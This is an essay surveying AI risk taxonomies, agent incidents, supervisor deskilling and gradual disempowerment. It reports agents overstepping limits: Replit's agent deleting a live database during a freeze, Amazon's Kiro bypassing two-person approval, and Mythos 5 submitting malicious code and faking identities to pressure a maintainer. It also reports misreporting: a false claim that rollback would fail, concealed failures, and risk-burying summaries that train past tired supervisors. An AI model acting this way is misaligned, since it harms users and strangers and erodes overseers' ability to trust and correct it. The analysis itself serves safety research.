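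The objection is that some severe harms are gradual, and no single model causes enough of the change to cross a threshold. Suppose ten successive models each lead hospital staff to make 5% fewer checks than before. A rule that blocks any model responsible for a 20% fall would allow all ten, but staff would end up making about 40% fewer checks (0.95^10 ≈ 0.6). The models could also come from ten companies, each accurately reporting that its own model had a small effect. This is one reason theories of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence through many small changes, cover more than individual models.

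When OpenAI's safety advisers judge a release, they consider the baseline risk from dangerous models that competitors have already deployed. This makes sense for a weapon recipe that is already easy to obtain. But if a company applied the same reasoning to reliance, it could justify each release by pointing out that people already depend on AI.

A defender of these frameworks can reply that other institutions are better placed to manage gradual harms. OpenAI made a similar argument about persuasion, and the argument is stronger for deskilling. A hospital can schedule days when doctors work without AI, and a medical board can test their unaided skills, but an AI developer can do neither. Delaying a new model also would not restore skills that doctors lost while using earlier ones.

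This reply justifies leaving most deskilling out of the threshold for releasing a model. It doesn't cover deskilling among a developer's own reviewers, because no hospital or medical board will maintain their skills. Outside institutions also need information that developers hold. The International AI Safety Report's figure for ChatGPT users in acute mental health crisis came from OpenAI, and a health regulator would struggle to produce one like it without the company's help.

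## Approaches that treat human and system risks as one process

An AI model can become more dangerous without changing if its expert reviewers lose practice. Several groups of researchers think such effects are common. A taxonomy that lists the experts' decline and the model's flaws under separate headings may describe both correctly, but it doesn't show that the decline made the flaws more dangerous. These researchers propose alternatives ranging from a single scale of autonomy to a theory of how whole societies lose control.

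### A single scale of autonomy

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) proposes levels for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI system that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. A separate scale of autonomy describes how people and AI divide the work, and the paper gives examples of the risks that each level of autonomy introduces.

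| Level | Role of the AI | Example of use | Risks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Sketching with a pencil | None beyond existing ones |
| 1 | Tool | Checking grammar | Deskilling, disruption of industries |
| 2 | Consultant | Summarizing documents on request | Over-trust, radicalization, targeted manipulation |
| 3 | Collaborator | Training at chess with an AI | Treating AI as human, rapid social change |
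| 4 | Expert | Leading scientific work under human guidance | Mass job losses, widespread ennui, decline of human exceptionalism |
| 5 | Agent | Acting as a fully autonomous personal assistant | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Because deskilling and misalignment are on the same scale of autonomy, a company deciding how much work to hand over to an AI system can consider the risks to its staff and the risks from the system together. Morris and colleagues say that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy but does not determine which level people use. For example, a driving examiner will still need a car that can't drive itself, even when other cars can drive themselves everywhere.

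However, a risk may extend beyond the level of autonomy where it first appears. Deskilling probably gets worse as autonomy increases. Someone who uses a grammar checker still writes their own letters, but they may not write at all once an agent handles all their correspondence. Over-trust also becomes more dangerous once a system can act on its own mistakes. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) lists inaccuracy and problems of trust among the risks that carry over from the underlying model to even the highest level of autonomy.

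Some risks ease as systems improve. Morris and colleagues, for example, expect more capable systems to make fewer task errors. But reducing system risks can increase human risks, as Bainbridge warned about automated plants. A table that lists only the new risks at each level can't show this effect.

Morris and colleagues assume that a level 5 system can act as people intend without continuous oversight and consult them when necessary. If a level 5 system turns out to be misaligned, someone has given full autonomy to a system that should not have had it. This is a form of over-trust, which first appears in the table at level 2, but the person who trusts too much is now a developer or an employer.

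### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, don't tie a risk to a level. They want evaluators to examine each risk at three layers:

- **Capability** covers what the system and its technical parts do, including its outputs and training data.
- **Human interaction** covers how people use the system and how it affects them.
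- **Systemic impact** covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

The main example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements, but whether those statements mislead anyone depends on who reads them and how the product labels them. Whether they damage public knowledge also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers.

The same method would work for an agent that manages servers, where a good result at one layer could hide a bad result at another. At the capability layer, a tester would count how often the agent mistakes a live system for a disposable copy. At the interaction layer, the tester would count how often engineers notice the mistake before approving the plan. At the systemic layer, the tester would ask whether the industry still had enough engineers who could rebuild a server by hand.

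Weidinger and colleagues take this approach from safety engineering. Engineers once assessed each component of a plant separately and added up the results. That method works poorly when people and software interact in many ways, because an accident can happen even when no part has failed. The layers also affect one another. For example, developers use human ratings to adjust a system, so the raters' opinions influence its behaviour.

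The paper lists six harm areas separately from its three layers, and it places over-reliance under human autonomy and integrity, with loss of critical thinking skills as an example. Because the list is separate, an entry keeps its place while evaluators study it at all three layers. Weidinger and colleagues also expect risk areas to remain, in changed form, as systems become more capable. This view fits deskilling better than assigning it to level 1 does.

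The team reviewed the evaluations it knew of up to October 2023 and found that most tested the capability layer, and few addressed harms to human autonomy at any layer. A later taxonomy of workplace agents extends the three layers. The layers help an evaluator decide where to look for risks, but they do not explain how human and system risks produce each other.

### How agents can wear down their supervisors

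Mitchell and colleagues proposed such a mechanism in August 2026. Their argument has five main premises:

1. **Agents need supervision while they run.** Nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and a review of the final output may come too late to reverse a deletion or a payment.
2. **Supervision takes particular abilities.** The supervisor must pay attention, know what the agent is doing and why, and understand the task well enough to judge it.
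3. **Heavy use of automation weakens those abilities.** People keep their skills by practising them, and an agent leaves them less to practise. Beginners may never learn the task at all.
4. **The supervisor is usually also the user.** The person who approves an agent's commands is often the one who handed over the work.
5. **Developers and employers do little to compensate.** They tell users to check the results but seldom provide the means to do it well.

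The paper's conclusion that "oversight degrades the overseer" is slightly stronger than its premises support, because premise 3 is mainly about using AI and only premise 4 connects use with oversight. A bank could employ supervisors who spend half the week processing loans without AI. They would still have trouble staying alert while watching an agent, but they would keep their knowledge of lending. The argument is strongest for people like Grigorev, who use AI and oversee it at the same time. Its overall strength depends on the size of the measured effects on skill and vigilance.

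The second half of the argument is that weaker supervision could change the system itself. Developers often train models on human feedback and judge agents by how often users approve their work. Suppose an agent can either state the danger of a risky plan clearly or bury it in a confident summary. An alert user rejects both versions, but a tired one approves the summary. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour such summaries, and the next version of the agent will be harder to supervise, even if nobody intends this.

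In this account, the tired user and the misleading agent make each other worse, whereas a two-sided taxonomy classifies the first as a human risk and the second as a system risk. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent that can predict what people won't inspect might hide its failures there. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or using substitutes for sources they could not reach.

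The paper describes the loop as a possibility, and the loop depends on users' approvals affecting later training. The paper also notes that developers increasingly use feedback from AI instead of humans, and treats this as another reason not to rely on human ratings to correct a system. But this shift would also weaken the loop, since tired users would have less influence on what the model learns. The loop is plausible, and companies could look for it by checking whether an agent's summaries become more confident as its users become less careful.

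One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorize actions in a plan already under way. This difference is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but people can also adapt by giving agents fewer permissions. Grigorev did so after his accident, and delete protections work even when he is tired.

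### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well at present, though not automatically. People steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company. They also have influence because the systems depend on them to work, pay taxes, staff the police and pass on ideas. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

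AI could then replace people in most of these roles. A company that insists on strict human oversight may lose business to one that does not, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. As social systems depend less on people, people have less power over them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that depend on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and the same could be true of a government funded by taxes from AI companies. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may also pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

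The paper argues that when governments try to fix a problem in one system, they can shift the burden to another. If a state supports everyone who has lost their job to AI, it replaces their income but makes them dependent on the state, just as the state stops depending on them. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them. In a milder version, they remain rich but have little say. In the worst case, they can't meet their basic needs, and humanity might die out.

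Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI system to seek power, and it could happen even if every system did exactly what its operator asked. It doesn't require automation bias either, since a manager who hands decisions to a more accurate system may be judging it correctly. This makes it the hardest case for a taxonomy that attributes risk to a fault in either the person or the machine. It also explains the kind of passive loss of control that the International AI Safety Report only partly covers, such as when a country's banks can no longer lend without AI.

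The main question is whether people can keep control of institutions that no longer need them. Retired people do not work, but they still vote and own shares. Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument against relying on ownership, which is that the English landed aristocracy started in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. This is weak evidence about AI, because the aristocracy lost power to other people and over several generations. The comparison with oil states is also mixed, because Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive, although Norway's government still needed human officials, soldiers and workers.

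*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people still did much of the work, they would keep much of their influence. Rapid progress since the paper came out makes the theory less likely to fail in this way, but it does not show that institutions will respond as the theory predicts.

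### Failures between people and agents

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a shared process to individual incidents. They classify what happened between an agent and the people who used or encountered it, rather than what the system produced or what harm followed. They chose this unit because a person's options during a failure depend on how much the agent does before involving someone again.

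The researchers searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They excluded 255 that involved no real agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown in an interaction, which left 695. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their searches had not returned, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the searches missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of all qualifying incidents. All 23 fitted the existing categories, so the omission affects the counts more than the taxonomy.

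The taxonomy has 12 failure modes in three stages, and one incident can involve several modes. Wang and colleagues coded autonomy as low if the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions, and as high if the agent took the lead and the user only delegated, approved or observed. They counted 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy ones.

| Stage | Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
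|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| During interaction | Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
| During interaction | Limited visibility of the agent's actions | 19 | 19 |
| During interaction | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| During interaction | Agent exceeds the request | 170 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 114 | 38 |
| When wrong | No time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
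| When wrong | Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 25 | 17 |
| When wrong | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Delegated authority spreads | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy emotional or cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 |

Every mode occurred at both settings, which is further evidence against tying risks to levels of autonomy. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot spent two hours declaring its love for a journalist who was trying to get it back to ordinary search. The chatbot had far less autonomy than level 5 in Morris and colleagues' table, yet it clearly wasn't behaving as its user wanted.

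When repair failed at low autonomy, the problem was usually something the system had said. For example, Microsoft Copilot falsely described a German journalist as a criminal, and the claim returned three days after its removal. At high autonomy, the agent's actions caused the problem, as when a Google agent asked to clear one project's cache deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin.

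An incident at Amazon shows why the interaction between a person and an AI system can be a better unit of analysis than either one alone. The company assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited an engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would not have helped, because the agent never had to wait for a second reviewer. A more capable model might not have avoided the problem either, because Amazon's setup gave the agent permissions meant for a person.

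Wang and colleagues conclude that the same model can fail differently on the same task, depending on its setup. The Amazon case makes this plausible, but the study compares different incidents involving different systems. Most of the high-autonomy cases are also more recent, so newer technology may explain some of the differences. A direct test, as Wang and colleagues recommend, would use the same model and task and change only the setup. It would also need more than two autonomy settings, because the study's "high" group combines users who approve a plan beforehand with users who only see a summary afterwards, and only those who approve the plan can prevent a mistake.

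The category for dependency is less convincing. It combines people who become emotionally attached to chatbots with people who stop supervising automation, much as MIT's subdomain 5.1 combines over-reliance with emotional dependence. One of the five high-autonomy cases involves a Tesla driver who died in a crash after using Autopilot regularly for months. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his final trip, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes. Finding only five cases doesn't show that such dependency is rare, because incident databases record events, while people usually stop supervising gradually.

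### Who has to act

Critics can object that a category covering the whole process doesn't make clear who should fix the problem. A company can send over-reliance to its training department and a faulty tool to its engineers, but "human-agent interaction failure" could go to either, and each might leave it to the other. The Eticas rule of one test per risk would also split many of these categories.

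Weidinger and colleagues divide responsibility according to who is best placed to evaluate each layer. The AI developer is primarily responsible for evaluating capabilities, and the company that builds an application is best placed to study how people use it. Governments and other outside groups are often best placed to assess effects on society. These roles can overlap, and one company may have to evaluate both capabilities and use.

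Mitchell and colleagues divide the safeguards between developers and the organizations that use agents. A developer could make users record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation. An employer could schedule regular periods of work without AI, or plant known errors in an agent's output and give reviewers who miss them a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers might use the data to judge performance. Employers would need to limit how they use the results.

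Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the Infocomm Media Development Authority in January 2026, advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and access in advance and to define checkpoints at which a person must approve its actions. It treats automation bias as a threat to human accountability, since people tend to over-trust a system that has performed reliably. It covers skill loss in a separate part on end users, which warns that agents may take over the entry-level work through which new staff learn and advises organizations to help users keep their basic skills. The framework thus makes the same organization responsible for approval, automation bias and skill loss. But an organization that assigns human accountability and end-user skills to different departments could miss that staff who lose their skills also become worse at approving an agent's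 actions.

The objection is much harder to answer for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. Governments could do all of this, but a country that acts alone may fall behind its competitors, and companies would have reasons to evade the rules. Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* likewise says much of the work comes after deployment and involves managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met, which no developer or employer can do alone.

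These approaches still divide the work on an individual agent, but by who can act rather than by where the fault appears to be. The maker of a coding agent would therefore have to find out how readily tired engineers approve its plans, even if the agent itself had passed every test.

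## Why the same incident lands in different categories

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. Each payment run takes 20 steps, such as reading an invoice, matching it to an order and entering the bank details, and the agent completes each step correctly 99.5% of the time. A person reviews every run before any money leaves the account. If errors at different steps are independent and the agent never corrects them, the chance that a run contains no error is 0.995^20, or about 90.5%. About 95 of every 1,000 runs will therefore contain at least one error.

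A reviewer who catches 90% of the faulty runs lets about 10 through, and one who catches 50% lets about 48 through. With the second reviewer, the company could still reduce that number to about 10 by using an agent whose steps are 99.9% reliable, because that agent makes an error in about 20 runs and the reviewer catches half of them.

| Faulty runs that get through | Reviewer catches 50% | Reviewer catches 90% |
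|---|---|---|
| Steps 99.5% reliable | 48 | 10 |
| Steps 99.9% reliable | 10 | 2 |

If the company makes both improvements, it goes from 48 bad runs to 2, and whichever improvement it makes first appears to prevent most of them. If it trains the reviewer first, the training prevents 38 bad runs and the better agent prevents another 8. If it improves the agent first, those numbers are reversed. An auditor who knew every number in this example would still need a rule to decide whether the original 48 were a human-side or a system-side problem.

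Real errors are often not independent. The agent gets about 100 steps wrong in 1,000 runs, but if a corrupted invoice typically caused errors in five steps of the same run, only about 20 runs would be faulty. The calculation also assumes that reviewers stay equally careful when the agent improves, which is doubtful. Both problems would change the numbers, but the company could still prevent the harm by improving either the agent or the review.

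### Replit's agent and the UK test

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an AI agent made by the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze on changes to live systems, and that the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but he recovered the data himself.

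Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible" and announced changes to the platform, including automatic separation of development and live databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known more about AI, the same things would still have happened, but he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage. His over-reliance therefore came after the deletion and affected the recovery, while Grigorev's came before his agent deleted anything.

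A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more alarming incident while running several models through a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Its staff had given the models internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, 10 of the 122 runs included unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, 19 in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

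In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no real-world harm.

The table below classifies both incidents. "Published" means that a project has released the label. "Inferred" means that the label comes from applying a framework's definitions to the facts, and that the organization that wrote the framework has not endorsed the label.

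| Framework | Replit deletion, 2025 | UK AISI test, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, by domain | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness (published) | 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals (inferred) |
| MIT, by cause | AI, unintentional, post-deployment (published) | AI, intentional, timing unclear (inferred) |
| NIST Generative AI Profile | No clear category for the deletion; Confabulation for the false advice (inferred) | Information Security (inferred) |
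| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction: reliability (inferred) | Malfunction: reliability, with warning signs of loss of control (inferred) |
| OWASP list for agents | ASI10, rogue agents (published) | ASI10, rogue agents (inferred) |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Excluded, as the harm is too small (inferred) | No severe harm, but evidence about cybersecurity, a tracked category (inferred) |

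The published MIT labels come from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, which marks them as machine-classified, so MIT's own coders might have chosen differently. The OWASP label comes from Sotiropoulos and colleagues. The timing of the UK incident is unclear because AISI tested the models in configurations that nobody can buy.

Every main entry in the table concerns the system, although people contributed to both incidents. Lemkin's misplaced trust would fit NIST's Human-AI Configuration or MIT's subdomain 5.1, but anyone who had to choose one category for the whole incident would probably base it on the deletion.

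### Five reasons for the disagreement

The frameworks put the Replit incident in different categories mainly because their sorting rules differ, not because they conflict over what the agent did. MIT's 7.3 covers systems that fail to perform reliably, while OWASP's rogue-agent entry covers systems that depart from their intended purpose. Replit's agent fits both descriptions because it deleted a database during a freeze.

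Classifications can differ even within one organization. In September 2025 a contributor to OWASP's table of agent incidents, almogbhl (2025), submitted a revision that still listed Replit under "Deceptive Behaviour", because the agent had generated false outputs to hide its mistakes. OWASP's threat list already had a category for rogue agents, and the same table used it for another incident. By December, OWASP was using the Replit case as its example of a rogue agent. The table also included an accident from the same month as the Replit incident, in which Google's coding tool, Gemini CLI, misunderstood instructions and wiped a user's directory. It was listed under unexpected remote code execution, although the AI Incident Database treats the two accidents as similar. Neither "Deceptive Behaviour" nor remote code execution shows that an agent destroyed someone's data by accident, because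 the first label is based on what the agent reported afterwards and the second on how the command ran.

Second, people disagree about who was responsible. The incident database uses MIT's entity code to record which entity, if any, a source presents as the main cause. The five news headlines attached to the Replit entry all blame the agent or Replit's service, so "AI" is the natural code. But Masad's main remedy was to separate development databases from live ones, which suggests that Replit's engineers had given the agent access it didn't need. A coder who focused on that remedy could reasonably choose "human".

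Responsibility is at least as hard to assign in the UK case. UK AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. It had allowed internet access without monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and it had not told the agent to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the exercise within the intended limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

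Frameworks also require different amounts of evidence. The label "rogue agent" describes conduct, so anyone who saw the logs could apply it to Mythos 5. Choosing between MIT's 7.1 and 7.3 requires some idea of why the model acted. In its written reasoning, it described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. If that was an honest mistake, the incident looks like a lack of capability (7.3).

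*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested that explanation. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 included. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

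The researchers conclude that Mythos 5 probably engages in "motivated reasoning", reasoning its way to whatever conclusion lets it complete the task. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also keep. This makes 7.1 a better label than 7.3, but that is still an inference, since the replays were simulations and much of the evidence is the model's own text, which may not reflect what caused its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and behaviour in six of the seven models they tested this way. Newer Anthropic models attacked less in a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment, so it is unclear whether they had improved.

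The same problem affects OWASP's earlier label for Replit, because "deceptive" implies more than "wrong". Lemkin was unsure whether the agent had made up its answer about the rollback or had no information about the recovery options.

Taxonomies also differ in how they measure severity. If a taxonomy counts the harm that actually occurred, the Replit incident was worse, because Lemkin temporarily lost his data and AISI found no harm. If it counts the harm that could have occurred, the UK incident was much worse. If the maintainer had accepted the code, everyone who installed the software might have been at risk, even though the model's conduct would have been the same. UK AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. Under OpenAI's framework, such a near miss can count as evidence about a model's capabilities, whereas a list of losses would omit it.

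The last reason is that the taxonomies were written at different times. NIST finished its Profile in July 2024, a year before the Replit incident. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say they designed the OWASP entries in response to incidents such as Replit's, so it is unsurprising that one of the entries fits it. The UK incident is a fairer test of the OWASP list because it happened seven months after the list came out, and the rogue-agent entry covers it well. MIT's 7.3 is older than both incidents and still fits the Replit one.

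Some of these disagreements should shrink over time. Further research could settle whether Mythos 5 belongs in 7.1, and NIST could add agents to its list. But people who agree on every fact can still disagree about which feature to sort by, whom to hold responsible and how much harm is enough, as they could with the payment agent.

### Separate labels for sources, failures and harms

One proposed solution is to classify risks, mechanisms and causes separately. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who object to lists that mix the three, point out that an auditor needs the risk to know what outcome to measure, the mechanism to know where to look, and the cause to know what to recommend. They compare this separation to the way medicine distinguishes diseases from symptoms and treatments.

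Eticas therefore defines each subcategory as a risk and lists its mechanisms in a separate field. The mechanism can also affect the grade. In the company's privacy tests, a model can reveal personal data that a user has just entered or data that it memorized during training. Eticas gives memorization its highest severity once the model reveals data in 30% of trials, but the threshold for data that a user entered is 60%, because that user is at least partly aware of the exposure. Similarly, if the payment agent made ten bad payments that a reviewer saw and approved, they might deserve a different grade from ten that never reached a reviewer, because the safeguard operated only in the first case.

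*AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, applies a similar idea to agents. AgentDoG is monitoring software that examines the full record of an agent's actions, since an agent can do something dangerous halfway through a task and still finish with a harmless message. Its designers object to lists that treat prompt injection and unauthorized access as parallel risks, because prompt injection is where a problem comes from and unauthorized access is something that follows. They give each incident three labels:

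- **Risk source**, or where the problem came from. There are eight options, such as a malicious user, a corrupted tool or a failure inside the agent.
- **Failure mode**, or how the agent went wrong. The eleven options include acting without confirmation, flawed planning and giving inaccurate information.
- **Real-world harm**, or what followed. There are ten options, such as financial, physical or psychological harm.

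These 29 labels allow 880 combinations, too many for an auditor to manage as a flat list. They also resolve part of the Replit disagreement. The source would be a failure inside the agent, the main failure mode an unconfirmed or over-privileged action, and the harm a loss of system security and integrity. A researcher interested in deleted data and one interested in agents that ignore instructions could then find the same incident under different labels, without having to agree on a single category.

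However, the three labels are hard to keep apart. *AgentDoG* classes unauthorized access as a real-world harm in its introduction, but a page later describes it as the way a risk appears in the agent's behaviour. Both descriptions are reasonable, because breaking into an account is something an agent does and also something the owner suffers. The disagreement over which category to use therefore remains, as a disagreement over labels.

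The UK incident is also hard to classify by harm. Mythos 5's attack failed, so the label would have to describe harm that didn't happen. An incident database could record actual and potential harm separately, but coders would then have to guess how bad the harm might have been.

None of AgentDoG's labels describes a reviewer who trusts an agent too much, which is a more serious omission for human-side risks. Both of its labels for user input involve malicious instructions, although the accompanying text includes users' honest mistakes as a possible source of harm. The only label for excessive trust applies to agents that don't check what their tools return. In the payment example, AgentDoG could record an internal failure, flawed planning and a financial loss, but the labels would be the same whether the reviewer caught 50% or 90% of errors. Anyone using them to find a remedy would see only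 the agent's part in the incident.

A fourth label, for oversight, would fix this. It could record whether a person reviewed the action, whether the reviewer approved it by mistake, and whether the agent bypassed the review. Lemkin's case would count as a bypass during the deletion and as misplaced trust during the recovery. In the UK case, the label would record that the testers had no live monitoring but a maintainer outside the institute stopped the attack.

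### The choice of a lead category

A database that allows multiple labels can record both the human and system sides of an incident, but its users often still have to choose one. Each incident must be counted in only one bar of a chart if the bars are to add up to the total, and a company has to decide which team will deal with a problem first.

The MIT labels for incidents already work partly this way. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a language-model pipeline has classified every case in the AI Incident Database by cause, domain, risk level under the EU AI Act, and severity across ten kinds of harm. The database's description of the taxonomy is labelled provisional. But within each set of labels the pipeline assigned the Replit entry a lead category, with only one subdomain and one entity, so a search of the database for over-reliance would not find Lemkin's mistake.

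Whether an incident counts under one subdomain or several can affect the statistics. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that between 2021 and 2025 the share of incidents involving a lack of capability or robustness fell, while the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose. If each incident counts under only one subdomain, a rise in AI scams will lower the share of every other category, even if systems are failing as often as before. Counting every relevant label would avoid this, but the 48 bad payment runs would then appear as 48 agent failures and 48 oversight failures, and a reader could mistakenly count 96 incidents.

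The best lead category can also depend on who is classifying the incident. Suppose training the payment reviewer costs $20,000, improving the agent costs $100,000, and either would reduce the bad runs from 48 to about 10. A company that can pay for only one should train the reviewer, and its risk register could reasonably put over-reliance first. Now suppose a vendor sells the same agent to 500 such companies. Improving the agent once would still cost $100,000, while training all 500 reviewers would cost $10 million, so the vendor should put the agent's reliability first for the same errors.

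Multiple labels make the dispute more useful without ending it, because the company and the vendor can agree that each bad run involved an agent's error and a missed check, and then argue about money and responsibility. With a single category, they would probably argue about what happened.

An organization can sometimes work on containment and alignment at the same time, as AISI did after its incident. It tightened controls on internet access and introduced live monitoring of its tests, while its researchers worked with Anthropic to investigate why the model had acted as it did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected", so the security team did not have to wait for an explanation of the model's behaviour. AISI had enough staff to do both, but a company with one safety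 engineer would have to decide which to do first.

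## Evidence on whether reliance on AI weakens human oversight

Labels can record that an agent made an error and a reviewer missed it, but not whether using the agent had made the reviewer worse at catching errors. If it had, a human-side risk would have contributed to a system-side harm, and treating the two separately would be harder to defend. Mitchell and colleagues argue that reliance on AI does weaken oversight in this way. To establish this, researchers would have to show that people who use AI lose skill or attention, that they then miss AI errors they would once have caught, and that the missed errors cause harm. Most of the available studies cover only one of these steps.

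### Detecting growths without AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. The study compared two sets of colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI: 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after.

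The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. This is a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 21% of the starting rate. If AI caused the whole drop, doctors working without it would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 than before.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI was the cause. The review mentions trends over time, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as other possible explanations. The link with AI remained after statistical adjustment, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The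 doctors may have been more tired or had less time for each patient.

The detection rate with AI also supports this doubt. With the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, according to the science news service Scimex. That is lower than their rate before AI was introduced, although randomized trials have generally found that such software raises detection. Perhaps the doctors had lost more skill than the software could make up for, but a change in patients or workload would also explain why detection was low afterward, both with and without the software.

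A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

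| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate after AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after removal were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent Polish estimate, 0.69, falls below that interval, so a lasting loss of that size seems unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. The two studies also counted different growths, and the Norwegian figures would not show a decline limited to those under 5 mm. The inexperienced doctors were still gaining practice, which could have hidden a loss.

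The results may be compatible because the Polish doctors were still using AI on some patients when they worked without it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, citing an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. Doctors used to waiting for a marker might search less widely for a while without having lost the skill.

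That would be a lapse of attention rather than deskilling in the strict sense. A lapse might end once the doctor spends some time without AI, while a lost skill needs retraining. Neither study measured oversight directly, because both tested what doctors could find alone, not whether they noticed the software's mistakes.

### Learning a new skill with AI

People who are still learning may be at greater risk because they have no established skill to fall back on. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to complete two tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used Trio, a code library none of them had used before, and the assistant could write a full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

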